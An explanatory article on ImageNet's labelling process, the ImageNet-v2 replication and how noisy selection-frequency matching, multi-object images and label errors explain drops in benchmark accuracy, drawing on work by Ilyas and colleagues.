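# Andrew Ilyas on ImageNet label quality, dataset replication and benchmark progress

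## How ImageNet was labelled, and what a second test set found

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image-recognition models. The version most papers use has 1,000 classes of object, and each photograph has exactly one of them as its label. A model's top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs from outside its training data for which its first guess matches the label. This became the standard measure of object recognition in the 2010s, and researchers generally took a higher score to mean a better model.

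Rising accuracy on ImageNet may mean that models have become better at recognising objects, or that they have become better at matching ImageNet's particular images to its particular labels. In 2020 a group of researchers, most of them at MIT, published two papers on this question at the International Conference on Machine Learning. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues) examined a second test set, which other researchers had made by repeating ImageNet's procedure and on which models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues) examined ImageNet's labels.

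Andrew Ilyas, then a doctoral student at MIT, co-wrote both papers. He and Logan Engstrom share first authorship of the paper on the second test set. Dimitris Tsipras and Shibani Santurkar share first authorship of the labelling paper, on which Ilyas is fourth of five authors. He is now a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Ilyas* page. He writes there that AI models are mostly unpredictable and that his research tries to change this.

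### From search query to label

The classes come from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the account by the benchmark's makers, describes choosing 1,000 of these concepts so that none lies above another, which means a list with "whippet" cannot also contain "dog". This rule keeps the classes from overlapping in meaning, but objects from different classes can still often appear in the same photograph. In 2012 the makers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds. The list has since included 120 breeds, many of which a layperson cannot tell apart.

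For each class, the makers then queried several image search engines with its WordNet synonyms. Search engines return only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the makers also searched for variants such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. A photograph returned for "whippet" could enter the dataset only as a whippet, whatever else it showed. Tsipras and colleagues call this label, set by the search query, the proposed label.

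Many search results have little to do with the query, so ImageNet's makers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to check them. A worker saw a grid of candidate photographs with the definition of one class and a link to Wikipedia, and ticked every photograph that contained an object of that class. The instructions told workers to tick a photograph even if it was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. Tsipras and colleagues call this the CONTAINS task, in which workers answer a yes-or-no question about a single label. Workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other 999 classes were, so the task does not catch certain kinds of error.

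Several workers judged each photograph, and it entered ImageNet only if a "convincing majority" voted for it. The number of votes needed depended on the class. A good consensus might take five workers for Burmese cats but far fewer for cats in general. ImageNet's makers first had at least ten workers vote on a random sample of images from each class, and used those votes to estimate how likely an image was to be good at a given level of agreement. They then collected votes on each remaining image until that estimate passed a fixed threshold.

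The procedure yielded about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The makers released the validation labels but kept the test labels secret, so most papers report accuracy on the validation set, in effect using it as the test set. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five errors. That precision of 99.7% is impressive for a dataset of this size, but the check counted only wrong labels, so a photograph with two equally valid labels would pass.

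### Selection frequency

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, turned the workers' votes into a number called the selection frequency. If ten workers see a photograph in a grid for the class "throne" and seven of them tick it, its selection frequency is 70%. A high value usually means the object is easy to see, while a low one suggests a confusing photograph or a wrong label. Engstrom and colleagues print example "throne" images, including one with a selection frequency of 61% and another with 100%.

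The selection frequency observed from ten workers is only an estimate of the true one, which is the rate at which all possible annotators would tick the image. If the true value is 0.7, the observed value from ten independent workers has a standard deviation of roughly 0.14, so readings of 0.6 or 0.8 are common.

### Building ImageNet-v2

Dataset replication means building a new test set by repeating the procedure that produced an old one, much as scientists replicate an experiment. Recht and colleagues wanted photographs that no developer had tuned a model on, collected from the same source by the same steps as the originals. They replicated the validation set, partly because most papers report accuracy on it and partly because nearly all its images come from one photo-sharing site, Flickr.

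They searched Flickr for photographs from the year after 11 July 2012, just after ImageNet's collection period, and extended this to two years for classes that ran short. They sorted results by upload date rather than by Flickr's "relevance" ranking, which may rely on models trained on ImageNet and could have filled the new set with images that are easy for those models to classify. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

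Workers on Mechanical Turk then did the CONTAINS task on grids of 48 images, with at least ten workers per grid. The researchers included at least six photographs from the original validation set in every grid, so the same workers produced selection frequencies for old and new images under the same conditions. This was good design, because ImageNet's makers never published their thresholds for each class and nobody could rehire the workers from 2010.

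The next step was statistic matching, Engstrom and colleagues' term for choosing new data so that a measured property has the same distribution as in the old data. Here the property was selection frequency. For each class, Recht and colleagues sorted the original images that workers had judged into five bins, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1.0, and then drew ten new images in the same proportions. In Engstrom and colleagues' example, if 40% of the original "goldfish" images lie in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, then four of the ten new ones must come from candidates in that bin. Matching each class separately made sense because classes differ so much. Images of "African elephant" mostly scored between 0.8 and 1.0, whereas workers often thought "nail" meant a fingernail rather than the fastener, which is its meaning in ImageNet, and the original images of that class scored low.

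Finally, the researchers looked at every chosen image themselves, removed mislabelled images and near-duplicates, and replaced them with new candidates. They did this in 33 rounds. The review could have shifted the distribution, but if anything it made the test easier, since the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used model, rose by about four points between the first version and the last. The finished set, ImageNet-v2, has 10,000 images. Their average selection frequency was 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original images.

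### What happened to accuracy

The new test set should have been no harder than the old one by the one measure of difficulty that the researchers had controlled, but every model did much worse on it. The table gives the top-1 accuracy, in per cent, of some of the models that Recht and colleagues tested, with each model's rank in the full list.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | Drop in points | Rank, old to new |
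|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 to 3 |
| NASNet-large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 to 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 to 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 11.8 | 30 to 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 to 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 to 64 |

Recht and colleagues estimated the loss at about five years of progress, based on top-5 accuracy. This measure counts a model as right if the label is among its five best guesses. The best model of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%, between the winners of the 2013 and 2014 ImageNet competitions.

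The order of the models hardly changed. A straight line describes the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.07 to 1.19. A model ten points ahead of another on the old images was therefore about eleven points ahead on the new ones. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested the stability of the ranking more harshly by building ImageNot, a dataset of ImageNet's scale that differs drastically in other respects. They trained and tested the main model architectures on it and found the same ranking as on ImageNet.

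### Why Recht and colleagues blamed harder images

To sort out the possible causes, Recht and colleagues split the gap into three parts. Write *L* for a model's error rate, *S* for the old test set and *S′* for the new one. Write *D* for the distribution of images from which the old procedure in effect drew its sample, and *D′* for the corresponding distribution behind the new set. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

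The last bracketed term is sampling error, which comes from the random choice of 10,000 test images. With a test set of that size, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval extends at most two, so sampling error cannot explain a drop of eleven points.

The first bracketed term, the adaptivity gap, measures adaptive overfitting, which is the inflation in test scores caused by researchers repeatedly tuning models against the same test set. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly selected for luck on the 50,000 validation images. Thousands of developers had done something like this for years, and the conventional wisdom was that a fresh test set would reveal the overfitting.

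The middle bracket is the distribution gap, which captures the effect of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data used to develop a model and the data used to test it. Here the shift would have to come from an unintended difference between the two collection efforts.

Adaptive overfitting and distribution shift both lower a model's score on the new test set, so looking at a single model can't separate them. Recht and colleagues separated them by comparing many models. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if adaptive overfitting were the main cause, they should lose more on new images, and the fitted slope would be below 1. The slope was above 1. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark that they also replicated, where the slope was 1.69.

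A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Recht and colleagues drew five new groups of 50,000 images from ImageNet's training data, held out each group in turn, and trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining training images plus the original validation set. Its top-5 accuracy was between 92.5% and 92.7% on the held-out images, about the same as on the validation set, but 84.7% on ImageNet-v2. If years of tuning had inflated scores on the validation images in particular, scores on the held-out groups should have been lower. The evidence is not conclusive, because developers also tune their models to fit the training images well.

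Recht and colleagues acknowledged that the slope would look the same if tuning had added the same number of points to every model's drop in accuracy. Ruling this out would require a set of images from the original collection that someone had kept hidden for years, and they knew of no such set for ImageNet.

That left the distribution gap, and the researchers had direct evidence that small choices in selecting images can change accuracy a lot. They built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. One used only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and average accuracy on it was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. The other used the ten most-selected images in each class, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. On ImageNet-v2, it was 11.8 points lower. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, yet the 14-point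 range between them is larger than the accuracy gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet convolutional networks the researchers tested. They concluded that the images in ImageNet-v2 were slightly harder, and that models had trouble going from easy images to hard ones.

They also offered a simple model of how harder images could lower every score and leave the ranking intact. Give each image a difficulty *τ* and each classifier a skill *s*, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², a classifier's accuracy on that set is

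$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Raising *μ* while *σ* stays fixed lowers the value inside the brackets by the same amount for every classifier. A drop of 0.34 would take one model from 82.9% to 72.9% and another from 56.5% to 43.0%, close to the actual results for PNASNet-large and AlexNet. The weaker model loses more points, so the line through the two has a slope of about 1.13. So a slope above 1 is roughly what we would expect from a uniform increase in difficulty. Such a slope is still evidence against overfitting that grows with time, but it only weakly supports Recht and colleagues' further conclusion that robustness improves as accuracy does.

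Recht and colleagues did not establish why the new images were harder. They suggested that small objects, photographic filters and unusual poses might contribute, and thought the annotators' subjective judgement was the most likely source of the mismatch. But they had matched the two sets on that judgement, and the new images had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues investigated this puzzle and traced most of the drop in accuracy to noise in the matching step.

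## How noisy matching made ImageNet-v2 harder

When Recht and colleagues matched the two test sets, they treated a Flickr photograph that seven of ten annotators had ticked as equivalent to an ImageNet photograph that seven of ten had ticked. Each of these scores is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many groups of ten annotators. But Engstrom and colleagues showed that the errors do not cancel across a test set of 10,000 images when researchers use the scores to choose the images.

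### Why unbiased readings give a biased match

Their simplest illustration uses two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and the coins in pile B are fair. To find coins in pile B that match those in pile A, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads all ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will pass. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they are still fair, and another ten flips would give about five heads each. Someone looking only at the first ten flips would wrongly conclude that they always land heads.

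With photographs the effect is weaker but has the same cause. The Flickr candidates still included the many poor search results that ImageNet's makers had filtered out of their own set. Now suppose that one image from each source gets a reading of 0.75. Among the Flickr candidates, there are more images with a true selection frequency below 0.75 that could have had a lucky draw of annotators than images above 0.75 that could have had an unlucky one. The Flickr image's true value is therefore probably lower than its reading. If most ImageNet images have true values above 0.75, the opposite holds for the ImageNet image. In symbols, with *s* for the true selection frequency, *ŝ* for the observed one and *i* for the source of the image, Bayes' rule gives

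$$p_i(s \mid \hat{s}) = \frac{p_i(s)\, p(\hat{s} \mid s)}{p_i(\hat{s})}$$

The noise term *p*(*ŝ* | *s*) is the same for both sources, but *p_i*(*s*), the distribution of true values in each source, differs. Tsipras and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ImageNet's own labels, arguing that because the images had already passed a filter, a low reading is more likely to be an underestimate than a sign of a bad label.

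Statisticians call the general effect regression to the mean. It can also bias policy evaluations, where researchers often compare a treated group with a similar untreated group. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* explains that matching the groups on their pre-treatment results reduces bias in some settings but in others creates it through regression to the mean.

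### A worked example

Engstrom and colleagues calculated the bias exactly for a simplified case. They modelled the true selection frequencies with beta distributions, which cover values between 0 and 1 and have a shape set by two positive numbers. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The Flickr candidates follow Beta(*a*, *b*), while ImageNet follows Beta(*a* + 1, *b*), which has a higher mean. Each image gets *n* independent votes, which give its observed selection frequency. The matching step accepts a Flickr image with a probability proportional to how much more common its observed frequency is in ImageNet than on Flickr. If the observed frequencies were exact, the accepted images would have the same distribution as ImageNet.

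With these distributions, the chance of accepting an image with *k* ticks is proportional to *k* + *a*. An image with true frequency *s* gets *ns* ticks on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to *ns* + *a*. A perfect match would need a chance proportional to *s* alone. The *ns* part turns the Flickr distribution into ImageNet's, and the *a* part leaves the Flickr distribution as it was. The accepted images are therefore a mixture:

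$$\frac{n}{n+a+b}\,\text{Beta}(a+1,b) \;+\; \frac{a+b}{n+a+b}\,\text{Beta}(a,b)$$

With *a* = *b* = 2 and ten annotators, ImageNet's mean is 0.6 and Flickr's is 0.5. The weights are 10/14 on the ImageNet distribution and 4/14 on the Flickr distribution, so the true mean of the replica is about 0.571. But the readings used for matching average 0.600, because the matching step forces them to agree with ImageNet's. The same effect appears among images that seven of ten annotators ticked, where the expected true value is about 0.667 for an image from ImageNet and 0.643 for one from Flickr.

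Adding annotators reduces the bias, but no finite number removes it. With 40, the weights are 40/44 and 4/44, and the replica's true mean rises to about 0.591. A researcher who checks the replica against the votes that selected it will find 0.600 however many annotators there were. The shortfall would show up only in votes from new annotators, which would average 0.571 or 0.591.

### Measuring the images again

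Engstrom and colleagues collected such votes for all of ImageNet-v2 and for part of the original validation set. They repeated the CONTAINS task with grids of 48 photographs: ten from ImageNet, ten from ImageNet-v2, 22 from other Flickr results and six controls from other classes. Forty annotators judged each photograph, in four groups of ten at different times within one week.

The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, each ±0.1 points. With Recht and colleagues' annotators, the averages had been 71% and 73%. ImageNet-v2 went from two points ahead of ImageNet to 4.5 points behind, a shift in the direction the matching argument predicts.

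Both averages had also risen a lot, so something about the annotation must have changed. To exclude that change from the comparison, Engstrom and colleagues looked for the bias in the votes that Recht and colleagues had collected.

They first varied the number of votes used for matching. With ten annotators per image, models scored about 12 points lower on the matched Flickr images than on ImageNet, and with five they scored about 14 points lower. Fewer votes give noisier measurements, so the drop should be larger with five annotators if noise is the cause. The gap was still shrinking at ten annotators, which suggests that more would have shrunk it further.

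Next, they matched on five votes per candidate and held out the rest. The replica's average selection frequency was 0.71, the same as ImageNet's, when measured with the votes used for matching, but 0.69 when measured with the held-out votes. Using the held-out votes is like flipping the chosen coins again. The drop is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, since the annotators, instructions and images were the same for both measurements.

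They also filtered the pool of candidates, using four held-out votes per image to keep only those that at least two of the four annotators had ticked, and then matched on five other votes as before. If matching worked properly, the starting pool should make no difference. The replicas from the filtered and full pools had average readings within 0.2 points of each other, but models were about three points more accurate on the one from the filtered pool.

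### Splitting the accuracy gap

A lower selection frequency matters only as far as it lowers accuracy. To measure this, Engstrom and colleagues defined the selection-adjusted accuracy, which is the accuracy a model would have on ImageNet-v2 if its images had the same distribution of true selection frequencies as ImageNet's. Write *g*(*s*) for the model's accuracy on ImageNet-v2 images with true selection frequency *s*, and *p*₁(*s*) for the distribution of *s* in ImageNet. Then

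$$A_{\text{adj}} = \int_0^1 g(s)\, p_1(s)\, ds$$

Suppose a model gets 80% of easy images right and 40% of hard ones, and that half of the new images are easy. Its accuracy on them is 60%. If three-quarters of the old images are easy, the adjusted accuracy is 70%, and ten points of any gap between the sets come from the mix of easy and hard images. The full gap splits in the same way:

$$A_{v1} - A_{v2} = (A_{v1} - A_{\text{adj}}) + (A_{\text{adj}} - A_{v2})$$

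The second bracket is the selection gap, the part associated with the difference in selection frequency. The first bracket is the remainder, which could come from other differences between the images or from adaptive overfitting. Neither Engstrom and colleagues nor Recht and colleagues had unused images from the original collection to separate those two causes.

They left out a further term for sampling error, saying the confidence intervals were at most 0.1 points. That looks too small compared with Recht and colleagues' figure of up to one point. Even one point is small next to the average gap of 11.7 points across the models they tested, but it matters more against the remaining gap they eventually found.

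### Three estimates

Nobody can observe an image's true selection frequency, so Engstrom and colleagues estimated the integral in three ways, each correcting for more of the noise than the one before.

The naive estimate treats the readings from 40 annotators as the true values. It groups the ImageNet-v2 images by their number of ticks, from 0 to 40, calculates the model's accuracy in each group, and weights the groups by their shares in ImageNet. Each group needs enough images to measure accuracy reliably, and halving the number of images barely changed the result. The naive estimate reduces the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. But it also matches on noisy readings, so it should still understate the adjusted accuracy. As expected, every model's adjusted accuracy rose as the researchers used more annotators.

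The jackknife, a standard statistical method from the 1950s, estimates how much bias is left by repeating the calculation with one annotator left out at a time and measuring how much the result changes. It assumes that the bias is roughly *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of annotators and *c* is a constant. Going from 40 annotators to 39 then changes the bias by *c*/(39 × 40), and multiplying that change by 39 gives the full bias of *c*/40. Engstrom and colleagues checked this assumption for ten models and found a nearly straight line, with a slight curve that suggests the jackknife corrects too little. The jackknife correction reduces the gap to 4.6 points.

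For the last estimate, they tried to recover the true frequencies with a statistical model. They assumed that the true frequencies in each test set follow a blend of three beta distributions and that every vote is an independent draw, and they looked for the blend that makes the observed votes most likely. They modeled *g*(*s*) as a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, and chose the curve that best reproduced the models' observed results after adding the voting noise back in. Putting both estimates into the integral leaves a gap of 3.6 ± 1.5 points, so the selection gap is 8.1 points, or about 70% of the original drop.

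The paper's abstract reports this last figure, which depends on the most assumptions. The result stayed similar when the researchers used fewer than half of the annotators and when they gave the model more than four times as many parameters. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on the number of curves, but they all keep the beta distributions, the spline and the assumption of independent votes. A reader who distrusts the curve fitting can use the naive estimate, which doesn't require it and still accounts for about half of the gap.

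### How well the estimate holds up

All three estimates rely on the new votes, which Engstrom and colleagues collected using a modified procedure. They paid about twice as much per grid and accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks. In an experiment they cite by Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti (2013), 16.4% of unscreened workers reported having had a fatal heart attack, compared with 0.4% of screened ones. Engstrom and colleagues also shuffled the images for each worker, stopped workers from judging the same image twice, and put more ImageNet and ImageNet-v2 images in every grid, so that a typical grid contained more images worth ticking.

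These changes probably explain why both averages rose. They seem less likely to have created a difference between the two sets, since the old and new images appeared side by side and workers did not know which was which. Discarding the votes of careless workers, about 10% of the total, changed the difference only from 4.5 to 4.6 points.

A more serious difficulty is that the shortfall was smaller in the original votes. In a replica matched on five annotators, the held-out original votes showed a shortfall of two to three points. ImageNet-v2 was matched on about ten, so its shortfall should have been smaller, but it was 4.5 points in the new votes. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the shortfall is a difference in averages, while the effect on accuracy depends on the whole distribution. For example, if half of the annotators ticked nothing, the shortfall would halve but the right correction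 to accuracy would stay the same.

This is correct, and careless workers may well have lowered the original averages, but that does not seem to be a sufficient explanation. If workers who ticked nothing fully explained why ImageNet's average was 71% rather than 85%, they would have reduced a deficit of 4.5 points only to about 3.8. Something other than matching noise may therefore have caused some of the deficit in the new votes. The selection gap of 8.1 points measures the difference in accuracy associated with the difference in selection frequency, whatever the cause of the latter.

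Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that the original votes are too few to settle the size of the correction, and claim only that the votes are consistent with their estimate. They base their argument on the following figures, which give the accuracy gap to ImageNet, in percentage points, that remains after naive matching.

| Annotators used for matching | Original votes, starting from the Flickr pool | New votes, starting from ImageNet-v2 |
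|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| 40 | not available | 5.7 |

Matching on ten annotators removes 8.6 points in the original data, about twice the 4.4 it removes in the new data. If the full correction is also twice as large, it comes to about 16 points and leaves a gap of about five, close to the published estimate. A different extrapolation leaves a much larger gap. If the gap is linear in 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of annotators, the original figures for five and ten annotators imply a gap of 10.4 points with unlimited annotators. The same method gives 6.1 for the new data, where the actual gap with 40 annotators is already smaller, so linear extrapolation overestimates the gap. Ten votes per image are too few to show by how much it does so for the original data. The original votes are good evidence that the bias exists, but the estimate of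 its size depends almost entirely on the new votes.

Some workers select more images than others regardless of what the images show, which makes the readings noisier than the statistical model assumes. Engstrom and colleagues expect that accounting for this would explain more of the drop and reduce the unexplained gap to less than 3.6 points.

The other problem, which they call task shift, is that workers in 2010 may have had a slightly different idea of what counts as a good "throne" from workers several years later. The ImageNet images had to satisfy the first group to enter the dataset, and the matching then compared them with new images using the second group's votes, whereas the ImageNet-v2 images only had to satisfy the second group. Images that have passed two somewhat different tests are likely to be clearer than images that have passed one, even if their selection frequencies are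 now equal. Task shift could account for part of the remainder, but correcting for it would require knowing how the original workers judged.

Selection frequency also doesn't show whether an image has more than one valid label, which later researchers have proposed as a main cause of the drop. As Tsipras and colleagues point out, a photograph of several objects can have a high selection frequency and still be hard for a model. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, found more than one valid label for about 48% of ImageNet-v2 images, compared with about 16% of ImageNet images. They tested 315 models, whose top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-v2. When they counted any valid label as correct, the drop ranged from 0 to 11 points, and for 78 models it was under one point.

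The gap between 48% and 16% is probably too large, because the labels for the two sets came from separate annotation projects with different procedures. Anzaku and colleagues also cite Shankar and colleagues, who labelled 1,000 images from each set and found several valid labels for 34.4% of the new images and 30.0% of the old. A 4.4-point difference could explain only a small part of the 11.7-point drop.

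## What the single ImageNet label misses

Counts of images with several valid labels vary partly because annotators answer different questions. ImageNet's original workers only answered whether one proposed label fit the image, a question Tsipras and colleagues call somewhat leading. If a photograph showed a desk with a monitor on it, they would have been right to confirm either "desk" or "monitor".

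### Annotating 10,000 images again

Tsipras and colleagues had new annotators classify 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, to find out what the photographs contained. People can't reliably choose among 1,000 classes that include two dozen terriers, so the researchers first drew up a short list of labels for each image. They combined the top five predictions of ten models, from AlexNet (56.5% top-1 accuracy) to EfficientNet-B7 (84.6%), and added the ImageNet label if no model had predicted it. Many predictions overlapped, leaving about 14 labels per image.

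Annotators then did the CONTAINS task for each of these labels, with nine people per grid. The researchers always kept the ImageNet label. They also kept labels that at least half of the annotators had ticked, and labels that even one annotator had ticked if they were far from the ImageNet label in WordNet, since these might describe another object. If this gave fewer than five labels, they added others with some ticks, and they usually cut longer lists to six.

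At this stage they set aside 3,089 images whose ImageNet label was selected more than twice as often as any other, and 150 whose ImageNet label nobody selected. The remaining 6,761 went to the CLASSIFY task. Nine annotators saw each image with its short list of labels, chose one label for every distinct object and identified the main object. Anyone who could not decide between two labels for the same object had to guess. "Car" and "car wheel" counted as two objects, because both labels can be right at once.

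Annotators often gave the same object different names, so the researchers had to work out which labels belonged together. Suppose one annotator chooses "Scotch terrier" and "soccer ball", and another chooses "toy terrier" and "soccer ball". Both saw two objects and neither chose both terriers, so the terrier labels probably describe one dog. The researchers tried every possible grouping and chose the one that best avoided combining labels an annotator had given to separate objects. They then gave each object its most popular label and used a majority vote to decide how many objects the image contained and which was the main one.

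Annotators had no label for an object if it was not in the ImageNet label or any model's top five guesses. All ten models were trained on ImageNet's single labels and may overlook the same small objects. The count of multi-object images is therefore probably too low.

### Images with several objects

Annotators found objects from two or more ImageNet classes in 2,156 of the 10,000 images. Some pairs recur, such as suit and tie, or space bar and keyboard.

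Every model's top-1 accuracy was about ten points lower on images with several objects than on images with one. Much of this gap comes from the scoring, since a model that answers "desk" for an image of a desk and a monitor gets no credit if the label is "monitor". Multi-label accuracy accepts a valid label for any object in the image, and by this measure the gap nearly vanished.

A guess is more likely to count as correct when an image has more valid labels, so equal scores do not show that models handle crowded scenes as well as simple ones. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found the same pattern. EVA-02, one of the most accurate models on ImageNet, scored 91.5% on images with one valid label and 92.3% on images with six or more. The researchers suggest that the many small objects in crowded scenes cancel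 the advantage of having more right answers.

In 650 of the multi-object images, most annotators named a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. Models still predicted the ImageNet label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, photographs labeled "pickelhaube", the spiked helmet of the Prussian army, often also show a military uniform. People tend to call the uniform the main object, while models predict "pickelhaube".

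Tsipras and colleagues infer that models exploit quirks of the dataset. Photographs labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet) often show a military uniform, but photographs labelled "military uniform" rarely show a pickelhaube. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the pickelhaube photographs show a uniform and 1% of the uniform photographs show a pickelhaube. If the classes are equally large, the probability that a photograph showing both is labelled "pickelhaube" is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 99%. A model trained to match the labels will learn to favour "pickelhaube" when both objects appear.

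The inference is sound for the choice between objects, because nothing in a photograph shows which object somebody searched for. But the paper also concludes that models use features "that humans are oblivious to", and the accuracy figures do not establish this. Annotators readily confirmed that the helmet was there. A model might recognise both objects and have learned which one ImageNet names, or it might answer "pickelhaube" for any old-fashioned uniform. These two models would behave differently on a photograph of a bareheaded soldier, but the paper does not test this.

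Volkov and colleagues' data give the inference some independent support. Their annotators marked an object as dominant if a viewer would notice it immediately. Across all multi-label images, EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet, gave a valid label 87% of the time, compared with 77% for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4. On the 668 of these images with a dominant object, EfficientNetV2 named a dominant object 71% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 78% of the time. We would expect this if training on ImageNet teaches a model which object the benchmark's label tends to describe. However, EVA-02 named a dominant object 77% of the time, so the effect isn't uniform across models trained on ImageNet.

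ImageNet's makers knew that photographs could contain several objects and proposed top-5 accuracy as a remedy. But this measure also excuses errors that have nothing to do with multiple objects. A model that mistakes a lone whippet for an Italian greyhound still counts as right if "whippet" is its fourth guess. Tsipras and colleagues looked at images where the ImageNet label was among a model's top five guesses but was not the first. For recent models, the first guess and the label named different objects in the photograph in only about 20% of these cases. Top-5 accuracy on multi-object images was also markedly higher than top-1 accuracy on single-object images. The two should be about equal if top-5 accuracy only removed confusion between objects.

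### Labels that annotators could not check

A photograph of a single object can also have a doubtful label. In the CONTAINS task, annotators ticked some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label for nearly 40% of the images, and at least half as often for more than 70%. The 40% includes ties, and a photograph of a car may get nine ticks out of nine for both "sports car" and "car wheel", so it is not an error rate. ImageNet's earlier filtering also biases the measured tick rates for its own labels, but the results hardly changed when the researchers used five annotators instead of nine, which should have made this bias worse. Even when annotators perceived only one object, they often confirmed several labels for it, sometimes as many as ten.

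Annotators settled on far fewer labels in the CLASSIFY task, and Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the CONTAINS task causes some of the confusion. Part of the reduction, however, follows from the rules, because each of the nine annotators could give an object only one label, so at most four labels could receive the two votes needed to count. Still, a worker who sees one plausible label has little reason to reject it, so workers in the CONTAINS task will often accept a photograph that a search engine returned for a similar but wrong class. The accuracy of such labels then depends mainly on the search engine.

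Annotators cannot tell some pairs of ImageNet classes apart. Models separate some of these pairs well, probably because the image searches for the two classes returned mostly different kinds of image. On other pairs, even the best models had accuracy below 40%, and no model was much better than chance at choosing between the two labels. Some labels are confused because they are close in meaning, as with "rifle" and "assault rifle". In other cases, the information shown to annotators overlapped. "Maillot" and "maillot, tank suit" share a name, and "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" had overlapping Wikipedia links. If two classes contain the same kinds of image in equal numbers, a model that relies only on recognising the object has an expected accuracy of at most 50%. To do better, it would have to use accidental differences between the two sets of images.

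In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues found 151 classes with such problems, in 48 groups. For example, WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but ImageNet's "sunglass" and "sunglasses" classes both contain sunglasses. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, was 73.5% accurate on the problematic classes and 86.6% accurate on the rest. The difference is partly because the researchers chose the groups by starting from classes on which another model made many errors.

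### Plain mislabelling

Tsipras and colleagues separated these systematic faults from ordinary labelling mistakes. Besides the 150 images whose ImageNet label no annotator confirmed, they found 119 whose label no annotator chose in the CLASSIFY task. Together these images make up 2.7% of the sample, about eight times the error rate that ImageNet's makers found in their own check. The figure is only a rough guide, because untrained annotators also reject correct labels for things they do not recognise and accept wrong labels.

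Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched the whole validation set for mistakes. They compared its labels with the class probabilities from a ResNet-50 and used the disagreements to estimate how often images of one class carried the label of another. This flagged 5,440 images, and five workers judged each of them. The researchers counted 2,916 errors, or about 6% of the validation set, but the total mixes different faults:

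| Workers' verdict | Images |
|---|---|
| A different label is correct | 1,428 |
| Both labels are correct | 597 |
| Neither label is correct | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

For the 597 images with two correct labels, the single ImageNet label is incomplete rather than wrong. But workers checked only flagged images, so the search must have missed some mistakes.

Correcting the errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 models. But on the 1,428 images with an agreed replacement label, the models that best matched the original labels did worst on the corrected ones. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that larger models reproduce systematic labelling errors more closely, just as models seem to learn which object in an image ImageNet labels. Their method may exaggerate the effect because a ResNet-50 had suggested the corrected labels, which favours models that behave like one.

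Duplicate photographs are less ambiguous evidence. Kisel and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that 797 validation images have pixel-for-pixel copies in the training set, always under a different label. ImageNet's makers had apparently removed duplicates only within each class, so a photograph that came up in the searches for two classes could pass the CONTAINS task twice. A model that has memorised the training copy will get the validation copy wrong. Without exact duplicates, EfficientNetV2's accuracy rises from 85.6% to 86.6%.

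Kisel and colleagues also hired an expert to check four classes from the weasel family. The labels were correct for 68% of the "mink" images, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% of "black-footed ferret", where most images showed domestic ferrets. More untrained annotators would not fix this, because they tend to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote then confirms.

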